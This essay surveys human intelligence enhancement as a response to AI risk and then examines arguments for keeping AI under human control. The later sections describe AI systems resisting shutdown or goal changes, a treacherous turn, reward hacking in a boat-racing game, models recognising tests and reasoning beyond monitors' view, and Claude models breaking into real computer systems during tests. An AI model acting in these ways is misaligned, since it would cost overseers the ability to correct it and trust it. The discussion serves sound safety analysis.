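In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil predicted that people would merge with machines. Microscopic robots would enter the brain through its blood vessels and connect its neurons to computers. The machine part of a person's mind would keep improving while the biological part stayed roughly the same, so by the 2040s the machine part would do most of the thinking. Kurzweil regarded the result as still human because it would have grown out of people. That is much less reassuring if the machine part has its own goals, because the biological part, with so little of the mind's ability, may have little influence over what the whole mind does.

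### Enhancement as protection from AI

Elon Musk, who helped found the brain implant company Neuralink in 2016, argued in a 2019 presentation that even a benign AI would leave people behind, but that a fast enough connection to the brain would let them keep up. People take in information quickly through their eyes but send it out slowly by typing with their thumbs, and Musk thought an implant could remove this bottleneck.

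Sam Altman, who had founded OpenAI with Musk and others, made a related argument in a short essay of December 2017, *The Merge*. He expected conflict if two species both wanted to be the dominant one. In his view, people could either serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or join with it and form one team. He was vague about how they would join, and suggested that electrodes in the brain and a close friendship with a chatbot might both count.

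Altman later helped to start a brain-interface company, Merge Labs, for the purpose. Gülen (2026) reports in *OpenAI secures largest stake in $250 million Merge Labs seed round* that investors valued it at $850 million when it emerged from secrecy in January 2026. Besides OpenAI, the reported backers included Bain Capital and the video-game billionaire Gabe Newell, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). OpenAI's stated reasons were more commercial than Altman's had been. The company wrote in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that technology becomes more useful each time people gain a more direct way to express what they want, and that brain interfaces would let anyone "seamlessly interact with AI".

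Connecting people's brains to an AI would let them exchange information with it, but wouldn't give it the same goals as people. If its goals conflicted with ours, the connection might give it a better way to influence people. Musk and Altman's proposal could help people keep up with a safe AI, but someone would still have to make the AI safe first.

Yudkowsky wants smarter people for that job. He and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, explain why in *Why would making humans smarter help?* on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their 2025 book. Their argument is roughly as follows.

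1. Alignment is probably solvable, but present researchers are nowhere near solving it and often can't tell a real solution from one that only seems right. Alchemists had the same trouble with gold.
2. People usually learn from their failures, but a failure with superintelligence could kill everyone.
3. Asking an AI for the solution doesn't help, because an AI clever enough to find one would be dangerous, and nobody could reliably check its answer.
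4. Cleverer people would be safer to ask, because they would have much the same brains and feelings as everyone else.
5. So governments should stop the development of superintelligence, and researchers should try to raise some people one or two steps above Einstein or von Neumann.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect enhanced people to win a race against AI. They write that enhancement would need "years or decades" after AI companies shut down, and that it would not save anyone from a breakthrough in 2028 or 2032. They call it the most promising of several options. They see it as a way to use the time a halt would provide, so anyone who thinks a halt is impossible should expect little protection from enhancement.

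The argument depends heavily on step 3. People might not need geniuses if they could check an AI's work on alignment one small piece at a time, as a computer checks a proof. But a proof checker would need a formal statement of what it means for an AI to be safe, and nobody has one.

### Choosing among embryos

Parents can already try to have a more intelligent child by choosing among embryos. In in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body. A laboratory then takes a few cells from each embryo, reads the DNA and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic differences. The parents start with the embryo that has the highest score. On average, they can expect

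expected gain = (expected maximum of n standard normal draws) × (spread of the genetic score among siblings)

The first term depends only on the number of embryos, n. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 is 1.54 on average. The second term is the standard deviation, in IQ points, of the score's predictions for embryos from the same parents. If the predictions are the same for every embryo, this term is zero and choosing the top embryo gains nothing.

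Carl Shulman, then a researcher at MIRI, and Bostrom assumed in 2014 that this spread was 7.5 points. That figure follows if genes account for half of the variation in IQ, half of the genetic variation occurs between siblings, and the score captures all of it, since 15 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 7.5. Selecting the best of ten embryos would then add 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blogger's account of their paper, compares this gain to the difference between a clerical and a professional job.

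No score was nearly that good. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, estimated that using the best score available in 2016 to choose among ten embryos would gain about 3 points. Scores have improved a lot since then. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) tested a new one on 4,642 pairs of British siblings. Comparing siblings keeps the effects of a good home, which embryos of the same parents would share anyway, from making a score look more predictive than it is. When one sibling's score was a standard deviation higher, that sibling did 0.355 standard deviations better on a short reasoning test. The test had only 13 questions, so it measured ability imprecisely. Correcting for this and including a smaller American sample raised the estimate to 0.448.

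Siblings' scores vary less than the population's, by a factor of about √2. The spread among siblings today is therefore 15 × 0.448 ÷ √2, or about 4.75 IQ points, and choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gives an expected gain of 1.54 × 4.75, or 7.3 points. Without the correction for the short test, the gain is 5.8 points.

| Embryos | Expected maximum, in standard deviations | Gain with the 2014 assumption | Gain with the 2026 score |
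|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 points | 5.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 points | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 points | 11.9 points |

Going from 10 embryos to 100 adds less than 5 points with the new score, because each extra embryo is less likely to beat the best so far. Real patients also gain less than the table suggests. Gwern put the typical number of embryos at about five, and noted that the best one may not survive freezing and the next may fail to implant. When he included such losses for two groups of IVF patients, the gain available in 2016 fell from about 3 points to 0.39 in one group and 0.68 in the other. A better score would raise both figures but would not reduce the number of embryos lost.

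The new score also calls for caution. RiotIQ's *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* connects it to Herasight, a company that sells embryo selection. The researchers kept the score's details secret for commercial reasons, and the journal's editor acknowledged that outsiders could not verify its predictions. The researchers did repeat their analyses with a score built from public data. Live Science (2026) also reported criticism that companies have no agreed standards for how accurate a score must be before they may use it to choose embryos, and that little compels them to reveal the studies behind their products. Still, *How to Make Superbabies*, a post on *LessWrong*, puts the gain from another company's service at 3 to 7 points, close to the calculated gain.

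A gain of 7 IQ points is modest for one child, but a small rise in the average greatly increases the number of people with exceptional scores, because a bell curve has thin tails. If every child gained 7 points, about four times as many would have an IQ above 145. Gwern doubted that more than about a tenth of Americans would ever use IVF, since it is expensive and unpleasant. If one child in ten gained 7 points, the number above 145 would rise by only about a third.

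### Breeding in the laboratory

Yudkowsky and Soares want people cleverer than von Neumann. Choosing from one batch of embryos won't produce them, but iterated embryo selection might. Researchers would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. Shulman and Bostrom thought each round might take six months or less. The EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* reports that the method could theoretically raise a trait by several standard deviations, and that the main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from stem cells.

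That obstacle remains serious. In September 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported that it had made 82 human eggs by putting the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs. About 9 per cent of them grew for several days after fertilisation, and all of those had abnormal chromosomes. Even if the method worked, each egg it made would use up a donated one, so it would be poorly suited to producing thousands of embryos.

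Nobody knows what the resulting people would be like either. Geneticists can test a genetic score only on people who exist, and the method aims for gene combinations that nobody has ever had. The children might also have so many genetic contributors that they would be only distantly related to the parents who raised them.

The children then have to grow up. An embryo that parents choose at the end of 2026 would become a 27-year-old with a doctorate in about 2054, or about 2064 if iterated selection takes ten years to develop. Gene editing and cloning would involve the same wait. Meanwhile, AI companies release more capable models every few months. A treatment that worked on adults would avoid this wait. Yudkowsky and Soares mention biotechnology researchers who see promising approaches, but are very uncertain whether any would work.

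A reader of *SRG 4*, an online discussion of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, replaced "machine" with "person" in I. J. Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion and asked whether the argument still worked. In this version, an ultraintelligent person could produce even better people, so there would be an intelligence explosion among humans, "provided that the person is docile enough". The argument works much as the original does, but each round takes a generation. Quick cycles of selection in a dish do not change this, because every cycle uses a score that today's researchers made, and enhanced people can't improve the method until they are old enough to do research.

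### Connecting brains to computers

A brain implant can start working within weeks of surgery, so there is no need to wait for a child to grow up. Neuralink implanted its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, in January 2024. He is paralysed below the shoulders and uses the implant to move a computer cursor. The company said that 12 people had received implants by September 2025.

Researchers measure the speed of such a connection by having the patient click on targets in a grid. In a grid of 30 by 30 squares, each correct click conveys about 9.8 bits, because it picks out one square in 900. Neuralink reported that Arbaugh reached 8 bits a second in 2024, or about 49 correct clicks a minute on a grid of that size. The previous record for a brain implant was 4.6 bits a second, and Neuralink's own engineers scored about 10 with an ordinary mouse.

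For Arbaugh this was an enormous improvement. Vinge thought in 1993 that 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients, and a tenth of that is enough to play video games and browse the web. But Musk wanted healthy people to keep up with AI, and a healthy person would gain nothing from an implant slower than a mouse.

More electrodes may not help much. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people type, speak, play video games and memorise cards at no more than a few tens of bits a second, and usually at about 10. The senses take in roughly a billion bits a second. If they are right, the bottleneck is the speed at which people form thoughts, and Musk is wrong that it is the speed at which they type with their thumbs. Zheng and Meister predicted that a Neuralink user would communicate at about 10 bits a second,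 however good the implant.

Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in *Superintelligence*. As *SRG 4* summarises it, he thought that implants carry serious health risks and have to compete with eyes and hands, which already work well. In Arbaugh's case, many of the implant's threads pulled out of the brain tissue within weeks, and Neuralink had to rewrite its software to make up for the lost signals. Bostrom also thought that people could not simply download knowledge from one another, because each brain stores concepts in its own way.

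Merge Labs hopes to avoid surgery. Bowden (2026) reports in *Sam Altman's Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI* that the company plans to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, and Gülen describes the technology as using ultrasound. This could make an interface much safer and cheaper, so healthy people might accept one, but the brain it connects to would be just as slow.

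The limit also matters for supervising AI. A person checking a long computer program can already see it on a screen, and the hard part is understanding it. Kurzweil's microscopic robots would address this by adding to the brain's capacity to think. Neuralink's results are about controlling a cursor faster, so they provide almost no evidence about whether adding to that capacity is possible.

### Copying a brain

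Mind uploading would remove the biological limits altogether. An uploaded researcher could run faster on better computers and copy themselves to work on different parts of a problem. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) suggested that uploading and iterated embryo selection may be the only two ways of raising human intelligence that could much improve the odds of getting Friendly AI first.

The largest brain scientists have completely mapped, down to the connections between its cells, is a fruit fly's. The international FlyWire project published the map in October 2024, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many. Researchers at Harvard and Google have also mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, which took 1,400 terabytes of data. A whole human brain is about a million times larger, so mapping it in the same detail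 would take more than a billion terabytes.

A bigger map alone would not be enough. Biologists have had a nearly complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, and they still can't simulate everything the worm does. The diagram shows which cells connect, but not exactly how strong each connection is, how chemicals that spread through the brain alter its activity, or how the connections change when the animal learns. An upload would need all of this information for one particular person, since a simulation with the wrong connection strengths might think like somebody else or not think at all.

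Some of it may matter less than people fear. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simple computer model from the fly's wiring and the likely type of each connection. It correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in tasting and feeding. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, together with recordings of about 75,000 of its neurons made while the mouse was alive. Such data should show how much of a neuron's behaviour one can infer from its connections.

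Brain emulation has progressed, but nobody has emulated even a mouse's brain. The work could also backfire. Bostrom warned that scientists might learn enough about the brain to build AI that works in similar ways before they could copy anyone, and such an AI would not have a human's motives. Anyone who hopes uploads will arrive first has to explain why AI companies would not use the same discoveries.

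### Whether smarter people would make AI safer

Even if one of these methods worked in time, the new geniuses might go to work for AI companies. MIRI took this worry seriously in 2013. It reasoned that building powerful AI is easier to divide among people working in parallel than making it friendly is, so more talent might speed up the dangerous work more than the safety work. But a smarter humanity might also be wiser, and MIRI did not know which effect would be larger.

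tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, answers this worry at length. (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification.) One of his arguments is the reversal test, which Bostrom helped to develop as a way of detecting bias towards the status quo. If someone thinks that making people smarter would increase the risk of extinction, tsvibt asks whether making them less smart would reduce it. He thinks it clearly would not. It would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence happened to be the safest, so making people smarter probably helps.

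The weak point is tsvibt's confident "no". Someone who believes that AI is the main danger, and that clever people are building it, could reasonably answer that a less intelligent species would be safer from AI. Such a species might never have invented the computer. It would be worse at dealing with pandemics and asteroids, but tsvibt is asking about the risk from AI.

His better argument is that doing good takes more knowledge than causing harm. Performing surgery, for example, takes far more knowledge than wounding someone with a knife. People can build a dangerous AI through trial and error because they survive the failed attempts and can try again. But they may have only one chance to make a superintelligence safe, so they need to understand it beforehand. If so, extra intelligence should help safety more than it helps recklessness. This applies only if the enhanced people work on safety,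 and AI company salaries give them a strong reason to do other work.

tsvibt also expects cleverer AI researchers to see the danger for themselves and stop. He admits that very clever people can deceive themselves. The present evidence isn't encouraging, because Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared computing's highest prize for their work on neural networks, and they disagree completely about the risk. Perhaps people far above their level would agree, but nobody can check this in advance.

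A halt would weaken MIRI's worry, since the new geniuses could not legally work on superintelligence. But some of them might still find a way to build it in secret with far fewer chips than an AI company uses today.

### Vinge's sinister elite

Even geniuses who worked on safety might be dangerous. Vinge worried about a "sinister elite" and about the deadly attitude to competition that people inherit from their evolutionary past.

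tsvibt's answer to the danger of an elite is wide access. If only a few people have a powerful technology, they may escape everyone else's control, but if nearly everyone has it, the majority also becomes better at restraining those who misuse it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people could reasonably fear a seizure of power. They would choose people who were already visibly altruistic, enhance them slowly and put them in a well-designed institution.

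These answers are hard to reconcile. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a "crack team" of genetically engineered geniuses, which is an elite by design, but tsvibt's reply works only if there is no elite. Yudkowsky and Soares's safeguard of selecting visibly altruistic people would work for adults with a known record, but the genetic methods they would probably have to use produce babies, whose characters nobody yet knows.

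Wide access would also be hard to achieve. Gwern thought that if only couples who already use IVF chose from hundreds of embryos, their children would dominate the next generation's elite. The 2026 score works best for people of European ancestry, because most of the data came from them. Its effect was about a third smaller in African Americans and about 40 per cent smaller in East Asian Americans, though the second figure comes from only 136 children. Even a free service would therefore help some families more than others.

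Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the concern about inherited aggression that the cleverest people alive have the same basic social feelings as everyone else. A little genetic evidence supports them. In the American sample, children with higher scores had slightly fewer behavioural problems such as aggression and rule-breaking. The association was weak, and upbringing may explain part of it because the comparison was between children in different families. It is also no evidence about people several standard deviations beyond the present range. Their reply is convincing for modest enhancement but less so the further enhancement goes, and their plan requires people who go further than anyone has.

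Vinge's worry is still not a reason to prefer AI. An ambitious genius needs sleep, grows old and has to persuade other people to help, while a hostile AI could copy itself. People also have thousands of years of experience restraining ambitious humans, though they often fail.

### Enhancement without a race

None of these routes seems likely to keep people level with AI unless governments hold AI back for decades. Falling behind would defeat Musk's purpose but hardly affect More's. More wanted people to live longer and think better because those things are good for them, and they remain good even if machines are smarter. People kept learning chess after computers became better at it. A patient whose implant lets them use a computer again benefits whether or not it helps humanity compete, although that is medicine rather than enhancement.

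Slightly better judgement could also help officials and voters handle AI more sensibly, even if they could not follow its reasoning. The cheapest gains need no new technology. One participant in the *SRG 4* discussion put the average gain from correcting iodine deficiency at 3 to 4 IQ points, about as much as an ideal choice between two or three embryos. Iodised salt costs very little, and it reaches children whose parents could never afford IVF.

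tsvibt suggests an indirect benefit for AI safety too. People want superintelligence partly because they hope it will cure cancer and ageing. If human researchers were already making rapid progress on both, there would be less reason to gamble on a machine. The effect is probably small, since companies and governments also want AI for profit and military power.

Yudkowsky and Soares think modest enhancement would do more good than harm even apart from AI. But they would rather join opponents of enhancement to shut down the AI companies now, and argue later about whether governments should ban or subsidise it.

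## The case for keeping AI under human control

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to shut down the AI companies because they expect superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. Many people in AI safety are less pessimistic, but most accept some version of their argument. A machine can become very capable without acquiring good goals, and most goals would give it reasons to gain resources and avoid correction. If it were much more capable than people, they might not get a second chance to make it safe.

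### Why a capable machine might have bad goals

The first step in the argument is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Bostrom named this the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). For example, making a chess program better at chess doesn't change its goal of winning. Yudkowsky had already changed his mind and adopted much the same view in 2002.

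The thesis shows only that a capable machine could have bad goals. The likelihood of this depends on how engineers give machines their goals, a process that can go wrong even if the engineers mean well.

People may ask an AI for the wrong thing, like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program found a lagoon where it could circle for ever, hitting the same three targets. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players did on average.

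Developers may also specify the right goal and get a system that pursues a different one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, describes a program that was rewarded for reaching a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it, the program often ran past it to the end. It had learned to go right, which looked the same as seeking the coin as long as the coin stayed at the end.

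Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on this second problem in their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well, rather than by writing its goals directly, and nobody can yet work out its goals from those numbers. The book compares this with natural selection, which favoured people who passed on their genes but produced a species that invented contraception. The comparison probably makes training look less controllable than it is, because engineers can look ahead, notice a bad result and change the training, which natural selection could not. Researchers would have to find out by experiment how much this helps.

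### Why most goals lead to the same behaviour

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. He argued that, without careful design, it would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and take resources from people. It could do all this without disliking anyone, because it can't win games while it is off and more computing power would help it win more. Stuart Russell made the point about being switched off in *Human Compatible* (2019) with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Omohundro's robot would also have a reason to stop people from changing its goals, since it would win less if it no longer cared about chess. Bostrom later called such aims convergent, because very different final goals lead to them.

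Suppose that a machine has a 90 per cent chance of completing its task if people leave it running, and a 10 per cent chance that somebody switches it off first. Its overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. Disabling the switch would raise that to 90 per cent. A machine that chose its actions only to maximize its chance of success would disable the switch, unless doing so lowered that chance by more than nine percentage points in some other way. The calculation is the same whether the task is to win at chess or to cure malaria.

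This argument applies to machines that plan towards a result and give little weight to anything else. A program that answers one question and stops has hardly any use for resources, and a system with many loosely held aims, including obedience, might give up its task if told to. But AI companies train their models to finish long tasks because customers will pay for that.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and a mistake in an outside firm's set-up had left the models connected to the internet. The company blamed both poor operational security and the models' "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". The incidents are a small example of what Omohundro predicted,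 but they aren't evidence that the models wanted power or would have resisted being shut down.

Russell thinks that engineers could remove a machine's incentive to resist being switched off by making it uncertain about what people want. He and three colleagues analysed the idea in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), and a simplified version shows how it works and when it fails. A machine has a plan that is worth +1 to people if it is good and −1 if it is bad. The machine assigns probability p to the plan being good. It can go ahead or let a person decide whether to switch it off. If the person switches it off, the value is 0. The person makes the wrong decision with probability e.

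value of going ahead = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

value of letting the person decide = p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e

Letting the person decide is better when the person's chance of being wrong, e, is less than the machine's, 1 − p. A machine that is 60 per cent sure of its plan should defer to anyone who errs less than 40 per cent of the time, while one that is 99 per cent sure should defer only to someone who errs less than 1 per cent of the time. A superintelligence would often have good reason to be surer than any person, so this incentive to defer weakens just as control becomes most important. The incentive also depends on the machine caring about what people want, and getting it to care is a large part of the problem engineers are trying to solve.

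### Why there might be no second attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares warn that even careful engineers cannot rely on learning from failure, because everything they learn will come from systems too weak to take over, and their methods must then work the first time a system is strong enough to do so.

Testing provides only limited evidence that an AI is safe. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which a machine with bad goals behaves well while it is weak, to avoid being corrected, and stops once people can no longer correct it. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could go rogue and succeed. Researchers can't safely test an AI in these situations, so they have to infer what it would do from how it behaves when it has no such chance. The problem is more pressing if Vinge was right to doubt that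 people could confine a superior mind, because they would then have to rely on the machine not to use its freedom against them.

Amadori and colleagues also describe a gradual loss of control that need not involve deceit, in which people hand over one economic, political or social function after another to AI. Each step might look sensible to those who take it, and people might discover only at the end that they cannot take the functions back.

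Some researchers expect enough warning to prevent an AI catastrophe. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects such arguments, including one from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who thought that AI systems would fail in lesser ways before they failed in ways that could cause extinction, and that people would learn from this. He put the chance of things going well by default at about 90 per cent. Events have partly supported him, since lesser failures have occurred and *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. But weaker systems would not display a treacherous turn. Even if Shah is right, a chance of about 10 per cent that things go badly is a very large risk when the worst case is extinction.

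The argument justifies great caution, though it does not prove that disaster is likely. Its weakest point is the assumption that training will leave a superintelligence with seriously wrong goals. If engineers can reliably give a machine good goals, the incentives Omohundro described are much less frightening, because the machine would gain resources for purposes people share.

### What people mean by control

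Some people who accept this argument want to control AI until they have good reason to trust it, some want humans to stay in charge permanently, and others want nobody to build superintelligence.

Anthropic published a constitution in January 2026 that it uses to train its general-access Claude models. In it, the company asks Claude to put safety ahead even of ethics when the two conflict. By safety it means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the present period of AI development. Claude may disagree, and may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not lie to the people overseeing it, sabotage their work or try to escape. Anthropic reasons that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without anyone knowing, including the model itself. The company says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows.

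It could take people a long time to become confident that an AI's values are good. Suppose that an AI with good values does 1 unit of harm by obeying people unnecessarily, and that an AI with bad values does 1,000 units of harm if people fail to correct it. Obedience is then the better policy until people are more than 99.9 per cent sure that the AI's values are good.

Microsoft comes closer to endorsing permanent human authority over AI. In September 2026 the company drafted a Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. According to *THE Journal*, a model would have to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than get round the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division,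 wrote in November 2025 that he wanted a "humanist superintelligence" that would always work for people. An AI built to that aim would presumably still take orders from its owners even if it had proved wiser and kinder than they were.

Transhumanists would also ask who counts as human if human authority over AI is permanent. If uploads and heavily enhanced people may give orders, an AI would have to obey some software minds and not others, depending on where they came from.

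The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done "safely and controllably", and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. A proof that alignment worked would not be enough to end the ban, because the public could still oppose development. Signers do not have to agree on what should happen after the ban, so a transhumanist who wants superintelligence and a conservative who hopes it is never built can both support the statement.

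Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but wants to slow it down. He proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place outside evaluators inside the companies, and govern how fast the most advanced AI develops. He also wants a speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", which is roughly the process that Good called an intelligence explosion. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He and the signers of the 2025 statement disagree less about principle than about the evidence and who has to produce it. The statement would make developers wait until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe, while Amodei would let developers continue, more slowly, unless they become convinced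 that it isn't.

### Whether people can control advanced AI

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), an assessment of the company's own models, rates it "very unlikely" that the company's tests have missed severe misalignment that shows up across most situations. But it rates the company's safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if the models do have such misalignment. The reassurance therefore depends heavily on the tests, and the report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

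In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, agreed that the risk was probably low. They attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than to Anthropic's training or safeguards working well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had seen only Anthropic's internal version, so they could not check much for themselves.

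If METR is right, the reassurance will no longer hold as the models improve, and they are improving quickly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Experiments on training are more encouraging. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score but not its behaviour in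 separate audits. This suggests that models can learn something like a reason for acting well and apply it in new situations, as people would need a superintelligence to do.

AI can also do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods that would reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods reduced all ten and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. This only slightly weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that people cannot get help with alignment from an AI, because the agents worked on faults that public tests can already measure, and nobody has a test for whether a superintelligence would act against its makers.

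Other evidence from Anthropic is less hopeful than *Teaching Claude Why*. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible because some kinds of training carry over much better than others, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

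Lindsey also reported that models are getting harder to monitor. Researchers have relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. But Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Lindsey's team is therefore trying to detect bad intentions from the activity inside the network. If this works, it could expose a treacherous turn in advance, which behavioural tests can't do.

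Cotra doubts that anyone can measure the risk properly yet. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but a good score may show only that training taught the model to do well on such tests. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. That view seems to fit the later evidence too. People can mostly control current systems, but nobody has shown that the same methods would work on a system able to defeat its overseers.

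### Whether competition makes restraint useless

Vinge thought that any country that held back would only ensure that another got there first. Anthropic's history gives this view some support. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's latest safety policy drops its earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility, and lists other decisions that cost the company money, such as strict filters against biological weapons.

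Amodei's answer to competition is a "race to the top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in adopting it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company that stays in front to set an example also makes its rivals hurry. Both effects are probably real. A rival can copy a safety practice within months, but if the best available practice isn't good enough for superintelligence, spreading it faster does not make up for having less time.

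A single company can't delay dangerous AI much by pausing alone. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei considered this delay very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Writing for the project, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a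 joint slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

Whether such a deal is possible depends partly on what each government believes about control. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters think that a small lead could become permanent once AI does the research, and that the winner could then disarm everyone else. This gives a government a strong reason to race only if it expects to control what it builds. If both governments expected to lose control, neither would gain by winning. A deal is hardest to reach with a government that trusts its own engineers but not its rival's, because it will see racing as the safe choice. Better evidence about alignment could therefore help diplomacy, even if that evidence was discouraging. The two countries have begun to talk, and Amodei welcomes a hotline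 between them for reporting AI incidents.

### What control would cost

If superintelligence would have cured diseases sooner, delaying it means some people will die who could have been saved. Supporters of restraint have to weigh those deaths against the reduction in risk. But researchers could still use existing models to look for treatments while development of the most capable systems is slowed or paused.

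Control might also wrong the machines. Wiener compared intelligent machines to slaves to make a point about danger, but the comparison becomes a moral one if an AI can suffer or has interests of its own. Nobody knows whether this is true of any present system, and Anthropic treats the question as open in its constitution. Even so, temporary control is fairly easy to defend, because people already restrict others who may be dangerous through no fault of their own, as in a quarantine. But a quarantine is fair only if it ends when the danger does, so this defence does not cover permanent control.

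The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza reject one possible defence of permanent human authority over AI, that engineers would make the machines happy to serve. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), they argue that if people make an AI that deserves moral consideration, they should give it enough self-respect to recognise its own worth. This argument does not apply to machines that feel nothing, which may be all that a hospital or a bank needs. Without a way to tell which machines feel nothing, the surest way to avoid wronging an AI is not to build one that might deserve moral consideration and would have to stay under human orders for ever.

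The last danger is that operators could misuse an AI that always obeyed them. They would gain whatever power it had, and a superintelligence's power might be enough to rule everyone else. Amadori and colleagues quote a warning that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and obedient machines would remove that check.

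Anthropic tries to restore the check by telling Claude not to help anyone seize illegitimate power, even if the request comes from Anthropic. This creates some conflict with human control, because operators don't fully control an AI that judges their orders. The company reduces the conflict by letting Claude refuse orders but not resist being switched off. A model that refuses to help with a coup but still accepts shutdown is no threat by itself.

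Claude's refusal may stop a customer or a rogue employee, but Claude should also accept retraining, so whoever controls the training could remove that refusal. Only people outside the company can guard against this, and they need to be able to see what happens inside. The terms of METR's October review let Anthropic veto publication, although it did not do so. In November, METR had access to extensive private data and the right to reveal whether Anthropic had removed anything from the review. Amodei wants the law to require every leading AI company to give evaluators access like an employee's. These evaluators could report an attempt to misuse a superintelligence, but someone with the power to stop it would still have to act in time.

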